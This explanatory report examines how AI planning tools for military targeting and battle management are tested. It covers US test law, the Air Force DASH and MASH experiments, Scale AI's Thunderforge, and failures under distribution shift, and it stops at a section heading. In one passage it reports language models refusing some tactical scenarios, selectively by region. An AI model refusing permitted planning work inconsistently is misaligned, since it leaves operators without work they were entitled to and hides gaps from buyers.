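# Evaluating AI planning tools for military use: capability demonstrations and operational reliability testing

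## How does a capability demonstration differ from an operational test?

AI planning tools are programs that use artificial intelligence to draft, compare or criticise military plans for a human staff. Buyers often first see such a tool at a capability demonstration, where it performs a task under conditions that its developer or sponsor chose. An operational test checks whether typical military users can accomplish a mission with the tool under realistic combat conditions. A successful demonstration shows that the tool can do the task, but not how often it will do so for an ordinary staff with patchy data and an enemy working against them. Most public rules and evidence come from the United States, and other armed forces may distinguish demonstrations from tests differently.

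### Assigning aircraft to targets

Suppose an air headquarters has twelve aircraft and must strike eight targets tomorrow, sending one aircraft to each. There are about 20 million ways to pair them (12 × 11 × 10 and so on down to 5). If each aircraft can carry either of two weapon loads, the number rises to about 5 billion, without counting choices of timing, routes or refuelling. Many of these combinations are useless because an aircraft lacks the range, a bomb is too small for a bunker, or a strike arrives before another crew has dealt with the radar guarding the approach.

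Staff officers turn a problem like this into courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out a mission, each with its own forces, timing and routes. One might hit all eight targets in a single night, using every available tanker. Another might attack the air defences on the first night and the remaining targets on the second, which is safer for the crews but gives the enemy a day to move things. The staff compares the options and the commander picks one.

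Ordinary optimisation software can search the pairings once someone has expressed the problem in numbers. A language model (an AI model trained on large amounts of text that produces text or actions in response to instructions) can start earlier, from the commander's written order, the intelligence reports and the maintenance log. People still decide what the mission is, which reports to believe and whether a proposed plan makes sense, and the commander decides whether to carry it out. This matters for testing because a bad plan usually goes ahead only after two failures, such as the tool assigning an aircraft that is in the repair shop and the officer checking the plan missing the error. The US Air Force has run public experiments on roughly this kind of planning problem.

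### Demonstrations, experiments and two kinds of test

A demonstration determines whether a prototype can do what its makers developed it to do, according to a Pentagon handbook on prototypes. Parts of the handbook appear in the Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, an online guide for officials who buy military equipment. In a demonstration of the strike planner, a room of officers might watch the tool take a prepared target list and display three courses of action a minute later.

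An experiment begins with a hypothesis and stresses the technology to find its limits. A tester might suspect that the tool's plans get worse as the target list grows, and so run it on ten targets, then thirty, then a hundred. If the plans fail at a hundred, the experiment has succeeded, because it has found a limit.

A developmental test checks whether a system meets its technical specification. Contractors and government testers both conduct these tests before initial production or deployment, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The specification for the strike planner might require a plan covering fifty targets within two minutes, with no aircraft sent beyond its range. Engineers can check both requirements in a laboratory. The tool could meet them and still be useless, for example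 if an officer needs three hours to type in the data.

An operational test should catch that. Testers put the tool in a working headquarters during an exercise, while radio links fail and an opposing force moves its launchers, and check whether the headquarters gets the right aircraft to the right targets in time. The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, matches developmental testing to verification (the system meets its requirements) and operational testing to validation (the system performs as intended).

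The US Air Force has traditionally done the two in sequence. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), an aircraft system that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, one that passes moves on to operational testing, and one that passes both is cleared for fielding. The study argues that this separation suits AI poorly because AI models in service are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data, so testing has to continue as those conditions change.

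### What US law requires

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines operational test and evaluation as a field test, "under realistic combat conditions", of weapons, equipment or munitions, or any of their key components, together with the evaluation of the results. The test is meant to determine whether the item is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". The definition mentions these users in stating the test's purpose, but its wording does not by itself require them to operate the item during the test.

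The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that took effect that December, requires operational tests to use trained operators and either the version of the system that units will receive or one representative of it. The tests must also include the threats the system is likely to face, including cyberattacks. The department issued a separate manual for AI-enabled systems on the same day.

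Section 139 also establishes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon test office. The President appoints the Director, and the Senate confirms the choice. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval, and may only advise on developmental testing. These rules separate the people who judge a system from the people whose careers depend on it, though GAO notes that the Secretary ordered staff cuts at the office in May 2025.

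Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* serves the same purpose by restricting contractors' involvement. Employees of the company that supplies a system may not be involved in conducting the operational test required for a major defence acquisition programme, unless the Secretary of Defense plans to use them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. Companies that helped to develop, produce or test a system also may not help set the criteria for data collection and evaluation, unless their only role was testing for the government.

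The exception matters for software because a vendor's expert who quietly rewords an officer's request to suit the language model can greatly change the resulting plans. If an air force intends to keep two of the vendor's engineers in the headquarters in wartime, they may also be there during the test, and the result then applies to a staff with that support. Engineers who will stay home in a war must stay out of the test.

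Section 4171 covers only major programmes for weapon systems. According to the Defense Science Board, a programme is major if it costs more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. Many planning tools will probably cost far less, and some may not count as weapon systems. However, the Department of Defense instruction limits contractors in much the same way during operational testing of any system it covers.

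Under section 4171, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until it has completed an initial operational test. An assessment does not count as that test if it rests exclusively on computer modelling, simulation, or an analysis of programme documents such as requirements and design specifications. The Pentagon instruction still allows testers to supplement a field test with simulations once they have verified and validated the model. But a planning tool supported only by high scores in a simulated campaign would not meet the condition, assuming the tool belonged to a programme large enough for the condition to apply.

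### Six questions to ask of any event

The table sets out the usual pattern. Real events vary a good deal, especially demonstrations and experiments.

| | Demonstration | Experiment | Developmental test | Operational test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the scenario? | The developer or sponsor | The experimenters, to suit the hypothesis | Engineers and testers, from the specification | A test team, from the missions the force expects to carry out |
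| Who operates the tool? | Vendor staff, or soldiers with vendor help | Whoever the hypothesis concerns | Engineers, sometimes military operators | Trained military users |
| Who scores it? | The sponsor or the audience, perhaps with no fixed score | The experimenters | Contractor and government testers | A test agency independent of the programme |
| Does the opponent react? | Only if the organiser wants it to | If the hypothesis calls for it | As far as the specification demands | Threats must be representative, and a live opposing force can react |
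| Who hears about failures? | Whoever the organiser tells | Anyone who reads the results, since failures are part of them | The programme, so that engineers can fix them | Readers of a mandatory report, including Congress for major programmes |
| Which decision follows? | Whether to keep developing or to start buying | What to build, or how to use it | Redesign, or go on to operational testing | Full production or fielding |

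The questions are more useful than the names of the events, because official usage is inconsistent. Pentagon slides from NDIA (2016), a defence industry association, list "demonstration experiments", which are effectively demonstrations because their object is to "recreate known truth". The Department of Defense instruction, however, counts an "operational demonstration" as one of five types of operational test. It applies to programmes on a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding. An independent test agency plans it, and if the system will go straight into service afterwards, the agency must run it as though it were a full initial operational test. A salesman who reports a successful "operational demonstration" could therefore mean either a quite rigorous test or a short demonstration at a trade show.

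A test with soldiers at the controls is not necessarily an operational test. The Department of Defense (2023) also wants developmental tests in which actual operators work through a scenario from end to end. These tests are developmental because they take place in a controlled environment and are meant to collect data on how people use the system and to reduce the risk of surprises later.

For a planning tool, the most important difference may be how the opponent behaves. An enemy can affect a radio mainly by jamming it, but the worth of a plan depends on what the enemy does after the commander issues it. If the target list stays fixed throughout a demonstration, the audience learns whether the tool can solve a static problem, but little about whether its plans would work against an opponent who moves.

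### Capable and reliable

Under the Department of Defense instruction, operational testers assess effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in a contested environment. Because this measures the unit's performance, a planner that produces excellent plans would still score badly if nobody in the headquarters trusted it. Operational suitability is the degree to which a force can put the system into field use and keep it there. It includes availability, safety, training, ease of use and compatibility with other equipment. Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. For the strike planner, this might mean producing a plan by morning despite losing the link to a distant data centre.

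The instruction lists reliability as one of many items under suitability. For machinery, reliability usually concerns breakdowns, but a planning tool could run for months without a crash while a tenth of its plans send aircraft to places they cannot reach. A broader definition is more useful for AI planning tools, with reliability meaning the probability that the system performs its task acceptably over a stated range of conditions. Somebody has to decide beforehand what an acceptable plan is and list the conditions.

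A tool can be capable without being reliable. Suppose the strike planner produces an acceptable plan 98% of the time when its data are complete and current. The rate falls to 80% when something changes late, such as a closed runway or a missing tanker, and to 40% when the enemy has jammed or falsified part of the data.

| Condition | Acceptable plans | Share of tasks in an exercise | Share of tasks in a war |
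| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data complete and current | 98% | 60% | 20% |
| Late change | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Data jammed or falsified | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall reliability** | | **about 87%** | **about 68%** |

The overall success rate is the average of the success rates in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs. For the exercise, this is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 0.87. In the war, the same software produces an unacceptable plan almost one time in three.

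The organiser of a demonstration reasonably supplies clean data. With clean data, each run has a 0.98 probability of success, so if the runs are independent, the probability that five in a row all succeed is 0.98^5, or about 90%. The audience would most likely see no failures, even though the tool fails nearly a third of the time in war. This can happen without any cheating, because the demonstration covers only one row of the table and the officers watching have no way to see the other two.

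### What demonstrations are good for

Demonstrations are still useful because they are the cheapest way to find out whether an idea is feasible. The National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) describes advanced technology demonstrations as a way to show a technology's maturity and potential, and to reduce technical risk, using informal processes that cost relatively little. An operational test of a tool that cannot yet read a target list would occupy a headquarters without producing useful results.

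Demonstrations also reveal requirements that nobody had thought to write down. An officer watching the strike planner may realise that she needs to see why it rejected an aircraft, because otherwise she would have to redo the work by hand. The Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* guide lists questions for prototyping projects, including whether the requirements are technically feasible, which ones must be traded against each other, and whether the intended way of using the system is valid. It is much better to answer these questions before signing a large contract.

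Users can also shape a design while changes are still cheap. At the "PlugTests" held at Hanscom Air Force Base, vendors connect their systems to accessible military networks and modify the systems on the spot, and operators try the prototypes and comment before the government awards a contract. According to the guide, participants in events of this type typically pay their own way. GAO counts repeated user feedback among the practices that let leading companies develop products quickly, and its auditors found that such practices were largely missing from Pentagon test policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. Major programmes are now expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. Language models change far faster, so the case for early and frequent contact with users is, if anything, stronger for planning tools than for aircraft.

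Changing the software during a capability demonstration helps improve the design but makes the event a poor way to measure reliability. If the vendor changes the software at eleven o'clock, the morning's failures and the afternoon's successes come from different versions, and combining them doesn't give a valid success rate for either one.

A buyer can learn more from a demonstration by asking about it afterwards. The Defense Science Board lists questions that officials should answer when judging whether a prototype is mature enough to leave the laboratory: who performed the test, how the setting differed from the operational one, how the results compared with expectations, what problems came up, and how they will be fixed. A vendor who can answer all five also helps the operational testers, who should first test the conditions that the demonstration did not reproduce.

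A failed demonstration is in some ways more informative than a successful one. If a strike planner fails on a scenario its maker chose, with clean data and the vendor's engineers in the room, an ordinary staff in wartime is unlikely to do better with it, and the buyer has learned this in an afternoon. Success on such a scenario is little evidence of how the planner would handle harder ones.

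## What have public trials of AI planning tools measured?

Public trials have mostly measured how many options AI planning tools produce and how quickly. Figures on quality are scarcer, and nobody has published enough detail to work out how reliable any of the tools would be for an ordinary staff. Nearly all the evidence comes from two US efforts: DASH, a series of Air Force experiments that began in 2025, and Thunderforge, a project to supply planning software to two military commands.

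### How the Air Force runs its experiments

In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the tools are tried out by air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. They have minutes to plan, whereas a headquarters preparing the next day's strikes has hours. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) reports that the Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. Each of the first three DASH events dealt with one of those 13.

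The experiments take place in unclassified offices in Las Vegas, which lets more companies take part. Officials described the routine in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025). Battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools to provide a baseline. Software teams watch, then spend two weeks writing code, testing it on scenarios similar to the baseline and getting feedback from the battle managers. The organisers then compare performance with and without the new software.

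Unlike most demonstrations, DASH has a baseline. But if the unaided run always comes first, the battle managers have had days of practice on similar problems by the time they use the finished tools, and some of the improvement would probably have appeared without any software. The usual remedy is to have half the crews start with the tool. The developers have also practised on scenarios much like the final one, so a good score is mainly evidence that a tool can handle the kind of problem its makers have just been studying.

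The officials in charge don't call these events tests. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz of the 805th Combat Training Squadron, which hosts them, told DefenseScoop that people expect to pass a test, whereas his squadron expects to "unlock new things" at these events. He said others then make the software ready for operations. His commander said the aim was to show that the process had improved, not that one vendor was better than another. This may be one reason the Air Force hasn't published results for each tool.

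The most detailed public list of scoring criteria comes from a five-day forerunner in September 2024, in which eight industry teams and one military team worked on courses of action. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* lists speed, correctness, completeness, user experience, and whether the software could measure the utility, cost and risk of an option. Completeness meant that the software accounted for every available asset and left out no good options. The officer in charge said that the results exceeded human ability, but that the data were not yet good enough for final assertions. Henley writes for an Air Force public affairs office, so this and the later releases are the service's own accounts.

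### DASH-1: choosing an action

In the first DASH, in April 2025, four industry teams and one military team built tools for US and Canadian battle managers. The task was to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports an initial analysis in which average decision time fell sevenfold when the battle managers had the tools. The software also responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team, described its errors as "on par with human error".

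According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the same mixed staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so the practice effect applies here. Practice could explain part of the seven-fold gain, though outsiders can't tell how much. It would be surprising if it explained all of it.

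The seven-fold figure describes people working with the software, while the counts of dilemmas and valid solutions describe the software itself. The Air Force has not reported how many of those solutions the battle managers accepted, or whether they accepted the right ones.

Cannon's comparison of errors could also mean two things. If the software and the humans had the same error *rate*, three times as many valid solutions would come with three times as many invalid ones. For example, if a crew made 20 proposals, 4 of them invalid, the software would have made 60, 12 of them invalid, and someone would have to find those 12. If the *number* of errors was the same, the software was considerably more accurate than the humans.

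### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

Six companies and one military team took part in the second event, DASH-2, in July 2025. Their tools had to pick the best weapon system available to destroy a given target. The outputs were probably closer to a list of weapons and supporting aircraft than to a complete plan, although the press and the Air Force general who described the results called them courses of action. The Air Force treats building the full sequence of actions around a strike as a separate decision, which DASH-3 addressed.

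The DASH wargame's scenario was a generic fight between a red side and a blue side, in which aircraft crossed into enemy territory, attacked and left. According to *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (DefenseScoop, 2025), by a reporter who watched part of the event, the teams tried out their code in 45-minute simulations. Developers often sat beside the battle managers, and some vendors ran the simulation themselves with instruction from airmen. Available weapons included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities. Several battle managers found this range challenging, and one said he lacked the training to use the other services' systems fully.

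In the best-known result, reported by Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports this as a 400-fold difference in speed, based on 320 seconds per option for the humans and 0.8 for the software. Comparing the total time taken to produce each set of options gives a ratio of 120. Col. John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster, and a battle manager there remembered the human baseline as about 10 minutes, not 16. These figures could all be correct if they refer to different runs or if Ohlund's is an average over the seven tools, but a buyer told only the 400-fold figure is getting the largest of three ratios from the same event.

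The option counts are just as hard to reconcile. The software generated 30 times more options than the human-only teams, and two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). (The Department of Defense adopted the name Department of War in 2025.) At Claude's rate of three options every 16 minutes, a crew would produce about 11 in an hour, so 6,000 would be more than 500 times as many. The factor of 30 may be an average that includes tools that produced far fewer options.

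The tools produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem, and no battle manager will read 300 options during a fight. Because the tools ranked their options, the quality of the top three or four matters far more to the user than the average quality. The Air Force hasn't published figures on how good the top-ranked options were.

Ohlund said that the software's error rate was "commensurate" with the humans'. He added that one vendor's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%. The first figure is a measurement and the second is an estimate. Claude was more reserved and said that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The two officers don't really contradict each other, since the humans may also have made a lot of mistakes, but Ohlund's comparison is hard to interpret without the human error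 rate.

The errors Claude described were subtle. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, gives his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. The weapon is real, the aircraft can carry it and the target is in range, so the option looks fine unless the reader considers the weather. Breaking Defense pointed out that such mistakes take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and said that a system for real use would take longer.

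The software may not have been entirely at fault. The squadron's commander told DefenseScoop that some experiments produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. A human considers the weather without being told to, but an algorithm has to be given the data. Nobody has said whether the infrared error occurred because the tool lacked weather data or because it failed to use it. A data feed would fix missing data, but if the tool had the data and didn't use it, the tool itself would need to be improved.

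DASH-2 may have had a better comparison group than DASH-1. According to The War Zone, human-only teams competed against teams with the software at the end of DASH-2. This comparison would remove much of the practice effect if both groups had practised equally, but there is no public account of how the organisers formed the teams.

### DASH-3: building courses of action

The third event, in September 2025, produced the most striking figures on quality. Six industry teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. This time the tools generated full courses of action for problems that included planning an airstrike, re-routing aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

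In the Air Force's January 2026 release *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley says the software generated courses of action in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing and routes. The best of the tools reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". Humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options counted as viable and tactically valid.

The professional battle managers produced unworkable plans half the time in the experiment, probably because the task was made unusually hard for them. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most had experience of air operations but had to combine air, sea, space and cyber forces within an hour. One was an enlisted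 airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data they knew from work.

People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of documents and spreadsheets covering the commander's intent and statistics on missiles and jammers. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, and the best software didn't. Accurate recall of a new briefing is an advantage in war, when staffs face unfamiliar problems. But the 48% comes from people working from a document they had just read, and an experienced staff using its own systems would probably do better.

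The 97% also depended on preparation. The company that made the tool had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts of the briefing into a form its algorithm could use. Its engineers did this before timing began, so the reported time of under a minute excludes it. The score therefore applies to clean data, not to jammed or falsified data. It is also the highest of seven tools' scores, and the highest score in a group tends to overstate the tool's actual performance, for statistical reasons explained in a later section. The Air Force has not published the average or the worst score.

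Weather was again a weakness because the simulation could not fully represent it. Staff inserted its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. It is unclear from the release whether the tools then had to revise their plans or the operators made the changes themselves.

Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations, which the release defines as incorrect or irrelevant outputs from an AI. Under that definition, at least some of the 3% of the best tool's options that failed would seem to count, so the organisers must have meant something narrower, such as invented aircraft or bases. A tool that invents nothing can still propose unworkable options, such as using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

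One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. It isn't clear how that fits with the 97%. An option might pass as viable and still need another ten minutes of an officer's work, in which case the comparison with the humans' 19 minutes overstates the software's speed advantage. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

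### MASH: three tools in a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force tried joining some of those steps in an event called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"). Six industry teams and one military team built tools for the three decisions the DASH events covered. In each simulation, one tool recommended what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to that action, and a third added the supporting forces and timing. The three tools came from different teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

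Chaining matters for reliability because errors can accumulate. If each of three tools gives an acceptable answer 90% of the time, and the errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole chain succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Thirteen steps at 97% each would succeed about 67% of the time. People checking the intermediate results would raise these figures, but an early error that misleads every later tool could make the final plan much worse than a single error suggests. MASH was a chance to measure this, but the Air Force has published no viability figures from it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was continuing and that initial trends showed decisions being made significantly faster.

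The only numbers come from one participant, Capt. Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. This kind of measurement is more useful than the eight seconds in DASH-2 because it covers the whole job as the team experienced it. But it is one officer's recollection, and his team also had a week to get better at the task.

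According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the volume and quality of the courses of action rose markedly in the second week. The developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. As in a demonstration, a success rate would therefore not describe any single version of the software. The operators were learning too, and they also served as the "expert evaluators" of the tools. If they also scored the courses of action, they were rating output they had helped to shape.

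### The event of July 2026

The Air Force held its next DASH, a two-week experiment, in July 2026 and reported on it in September. The experiment used tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, which included Air Force battle managers.

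Two features of the design look like improvements. Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the fight, so crews had to cope with changes to what they were allowed to do. Laboratory software also recorded performance in each baseline run and each run with vendors' tools, and showed the figures to vendors and operators immediately. The release contains none of these figures. Ohlund said that the experiment focused on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and that the series was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios". This may mean that the enemy side adapted to the crew's plans, but the release does not describe the enemy's behavior.

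### What the Air Force has not published

No technical report on any of these events appears to be public. The public record consists of press releases, officials' remarks and a few journalists' observations. The Air Force probably has much of the missing information, since its researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload during DASH-2 and recorded every trial in July 2026.

The most serious omission from the releases is the standard the Air Force used for calling an option viable. A judge might check only whether the aircraft have enough fuel and carry weapons suited to the target. A stricter judge might run the plan in a simulation to see whether the target is destroyed and the crews return. A tool could score 97% on the first standard and far lower on the second.

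It is also unknown whether the judges could tell who had written each option. An officer who distrusts software may mark it down, while one who has spent two weeks helping to improve a tool may want it to win. Putting every option into the same format and removing the author's name would be a simple precaution. The public record for all five events omits both the standard and whether authorship was hidden from the judges. The table lists the other gaps.

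| Event | Number of scenarios and options | Spread across tools | Did the opponent react to the plans? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Not public | Only combined figures | Not public |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | About 20 problems in one hour-long run, with over 6,000 options from each of two tools; human total not public | About 70% valid for one tool; the rest not public | A "dynamic" scenario with an enemy side; its response to plans not public |
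| DASH-3, September 2025 | Not public | 97% for the best tool; the rest not public | Not public |
| MASH, May 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not public | Not public | Rules of engagement changed; the enemy's behaviour not public |

Without the missing totals, readers can't tell how much confidence the percentages justify. In DASH-3, the humans' 48% could be 12 viable options out of 25, and the tool's 97% could be 32 out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000. The result from 1,000 options would justify much more confidence than the one from 33, as the later section on the number of trials explains.

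### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

Thunderforge concerns larger and slower decisions than DASH. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced a prototype contract for it with Scale AI. The weapons maker Anduril was to contribute its Lattice software, and Microsoft its language models. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*. The military wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft operation plans and orders, and play out courses of action to compare their advantages and risks. The parties did not disclose the contract's value (Defense One, 2025).

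The first public sign of Thunderforge's use came from Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staffs in the Pacific face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that an Indo-Pacific Command official said shortly beforehand that Thunderforge would be used in the second half of the exercise, and that the command was using language models to assess courses of action. IEEE Spectrum later reported that the command had tried some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, which was probably the same event. Neither account includes any results. Pacific Sentry also helps the command's units earn certification as ready for combat, so it is a realistic place to try a tool, but it is not designed to compare planning with and without one.

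IEEE Spectrum's report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, described Thunderforge as still in its early stages. Several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) would each criticise a war plan from the viewpoint of a different military domain. Bryce Goodman, who led the programme for the Defense Innovation Unit, acknowledged that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. He said such output seems thoughtful until someone examines the reasoning and finds no real coherence in it. His warning was anecdotal, and no error rate for Thunderforge is public.

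The only number attached to Thunderforge comes from its vendor, Scale AI. In a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%" and advertises an eBook with results from Thunderforge. The page omits how long planning took without the software and who did it.

The only public mention of a baseline is in an October 2026 news item about the eBook. *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. A trial with control groups would be better evidence than anything released about DASH, but the item does not name the organisation, give the number of teams or state whether they were using Thunderforge itself. The 36% figure is Scale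 AI's claim, and the study behind it has not been published.

The result in the item is also narrower than the one in the advertisement. It concerns mission analysis, the early stage in which a staff works out what its orders require and what might prevent it from carrying them out. If that stage took a quarter of the planning time, cutting it by 36% would shorten the whole process by only 9%. The phrase "36% faster" is also ambiguous. A ten-hour job would take 6.4 hours if the time fell by 36%, but about 7.4 hours if the staff worked at 1.36 times its former speed.

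A small trial reported in Small Wars Journal (2026) compared the time a human staff and a set of AI agents took to do mission analysis. The human staff took approximately five hours, including half an hour of rehearsals, for which the AI side had no equivalent. The AI agents took two hours, one for setting them up and one for generating the products. This was a saving of 60%, which would have been 80% if setup had been left out. The breakdown makes clear what was timed, but a single comparison can't show how the times would vary between staffs.

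Much of the gap between the advertised 36% and the 400-fold speed-up from DASH-2 probably arises because the first figure describes teams completing a piece of staff work, while the second describes software generating a list. A commander has to wait for the completed staff work, which includes checking the list. A later section discusses the time this checking takes.

### What each trial supports

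| Trial | What it supports | What it leaves untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-1 | Small teams can quickly build software that helps battle managers choose actions faster in a simulation | How much of the gain came from practice, and whether users rejected the bad options |
| DASH-2 | Software can list far more weapon options than a crew in the same time, though some contain subtle errors | The quality of the top-ranked options, and performance with full weather data |
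| DASH-3 | At least one tool, with carefully prepared data, can outperform people on problems unfamiliar to them | Raw or damaged data, and a comparison with an experienced staff using its own systems |
| MASH | Tools from different companies can pass work along a chain of three decisions | How often the plan at the end of the chain is viable |
| DASH, July 2026 | The Air Force can run such comparisons while the rules of engagement change | Whether the tools improved the results, since no figures are public |
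| Thunderforge exercise, June 2025 | A major command could try early versions in a headquarters exercise | Plan quality and planning time compared with the same staff without the tool |
| Scale AI's 36% claim | Mission analysis may be faster with AI, if the unnamed study was sound | The other stages of planning, and any effect on the outcome of an operation |

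## Why can a tool that did well in a demonstration fail in war?

In war, a planning tool faces cases that its demonstration left out, an enemy who interferes with the data, and a commander whose aims may differ from what the tool's makers chose to score. No armed force appears to have published results for the same planning tool in both clean and wartime conditions, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on language models and from older military software that recognised objects in images.

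### New terrain, weapons and rules

Engineers call it distribution shift when the cases a system handles in use differ from those on which they built or tested it. Suppose the strike planner did well in a demonstration over a desert with only US Air Force fighters, which refuel through a rigid boom. In the war, the headquarters also has allied jets, many of which refuel from a hose. If the tool has never had to match jets to tankers by refueling method, it may send them to a tanker they can't use. A new rule of engagement, such as a ban on heavy bombs near hospitals, could cause a similar failure.

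The best-known military examples come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* cites Bloomberg figures in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The soldiers' figure isn't specific to snow, so it is unclear how much snow would have reduced their accuracy.

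A system may also give no warning that conditions have changed. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting AI was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. An officer who checked only the low-confidence outputs would have missed most of the errors.

These were image-recognition systems, and a language model that writes plans works quite differently. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested planning more directly. It gave nine language models 136 tactical problems based on conflicts since 1945, without the names of the countries and places. AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The judges were three of the nine models, though they followed checklists written by human experts.

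The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.84. It scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. Claude scored 0.95 when the two sides were fairly evenly matched and 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong. Li and colleagues suggest that models do best on conventional wars between states because their training text covers those wars thoroughly. That is plausible, but cities and lopsided fights are also harder, and human officers would probably score lower there too. A demonstration in open desert would have overstated how well these models plan in a city.

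The setting even affected whether the models answered. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the problems and Claude refused 8%. The commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. A version sold to an armed force might have looser limits, but a vendor could still demonstrate a tool on one region without anyone discovering that it refuses to plan for another.

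A prototype can reach level 7 out of 9 on the Pentagon's usual scale of technical maturity by working in an operational environment, then fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the scale misses this problem.

### Problems the model has seen before

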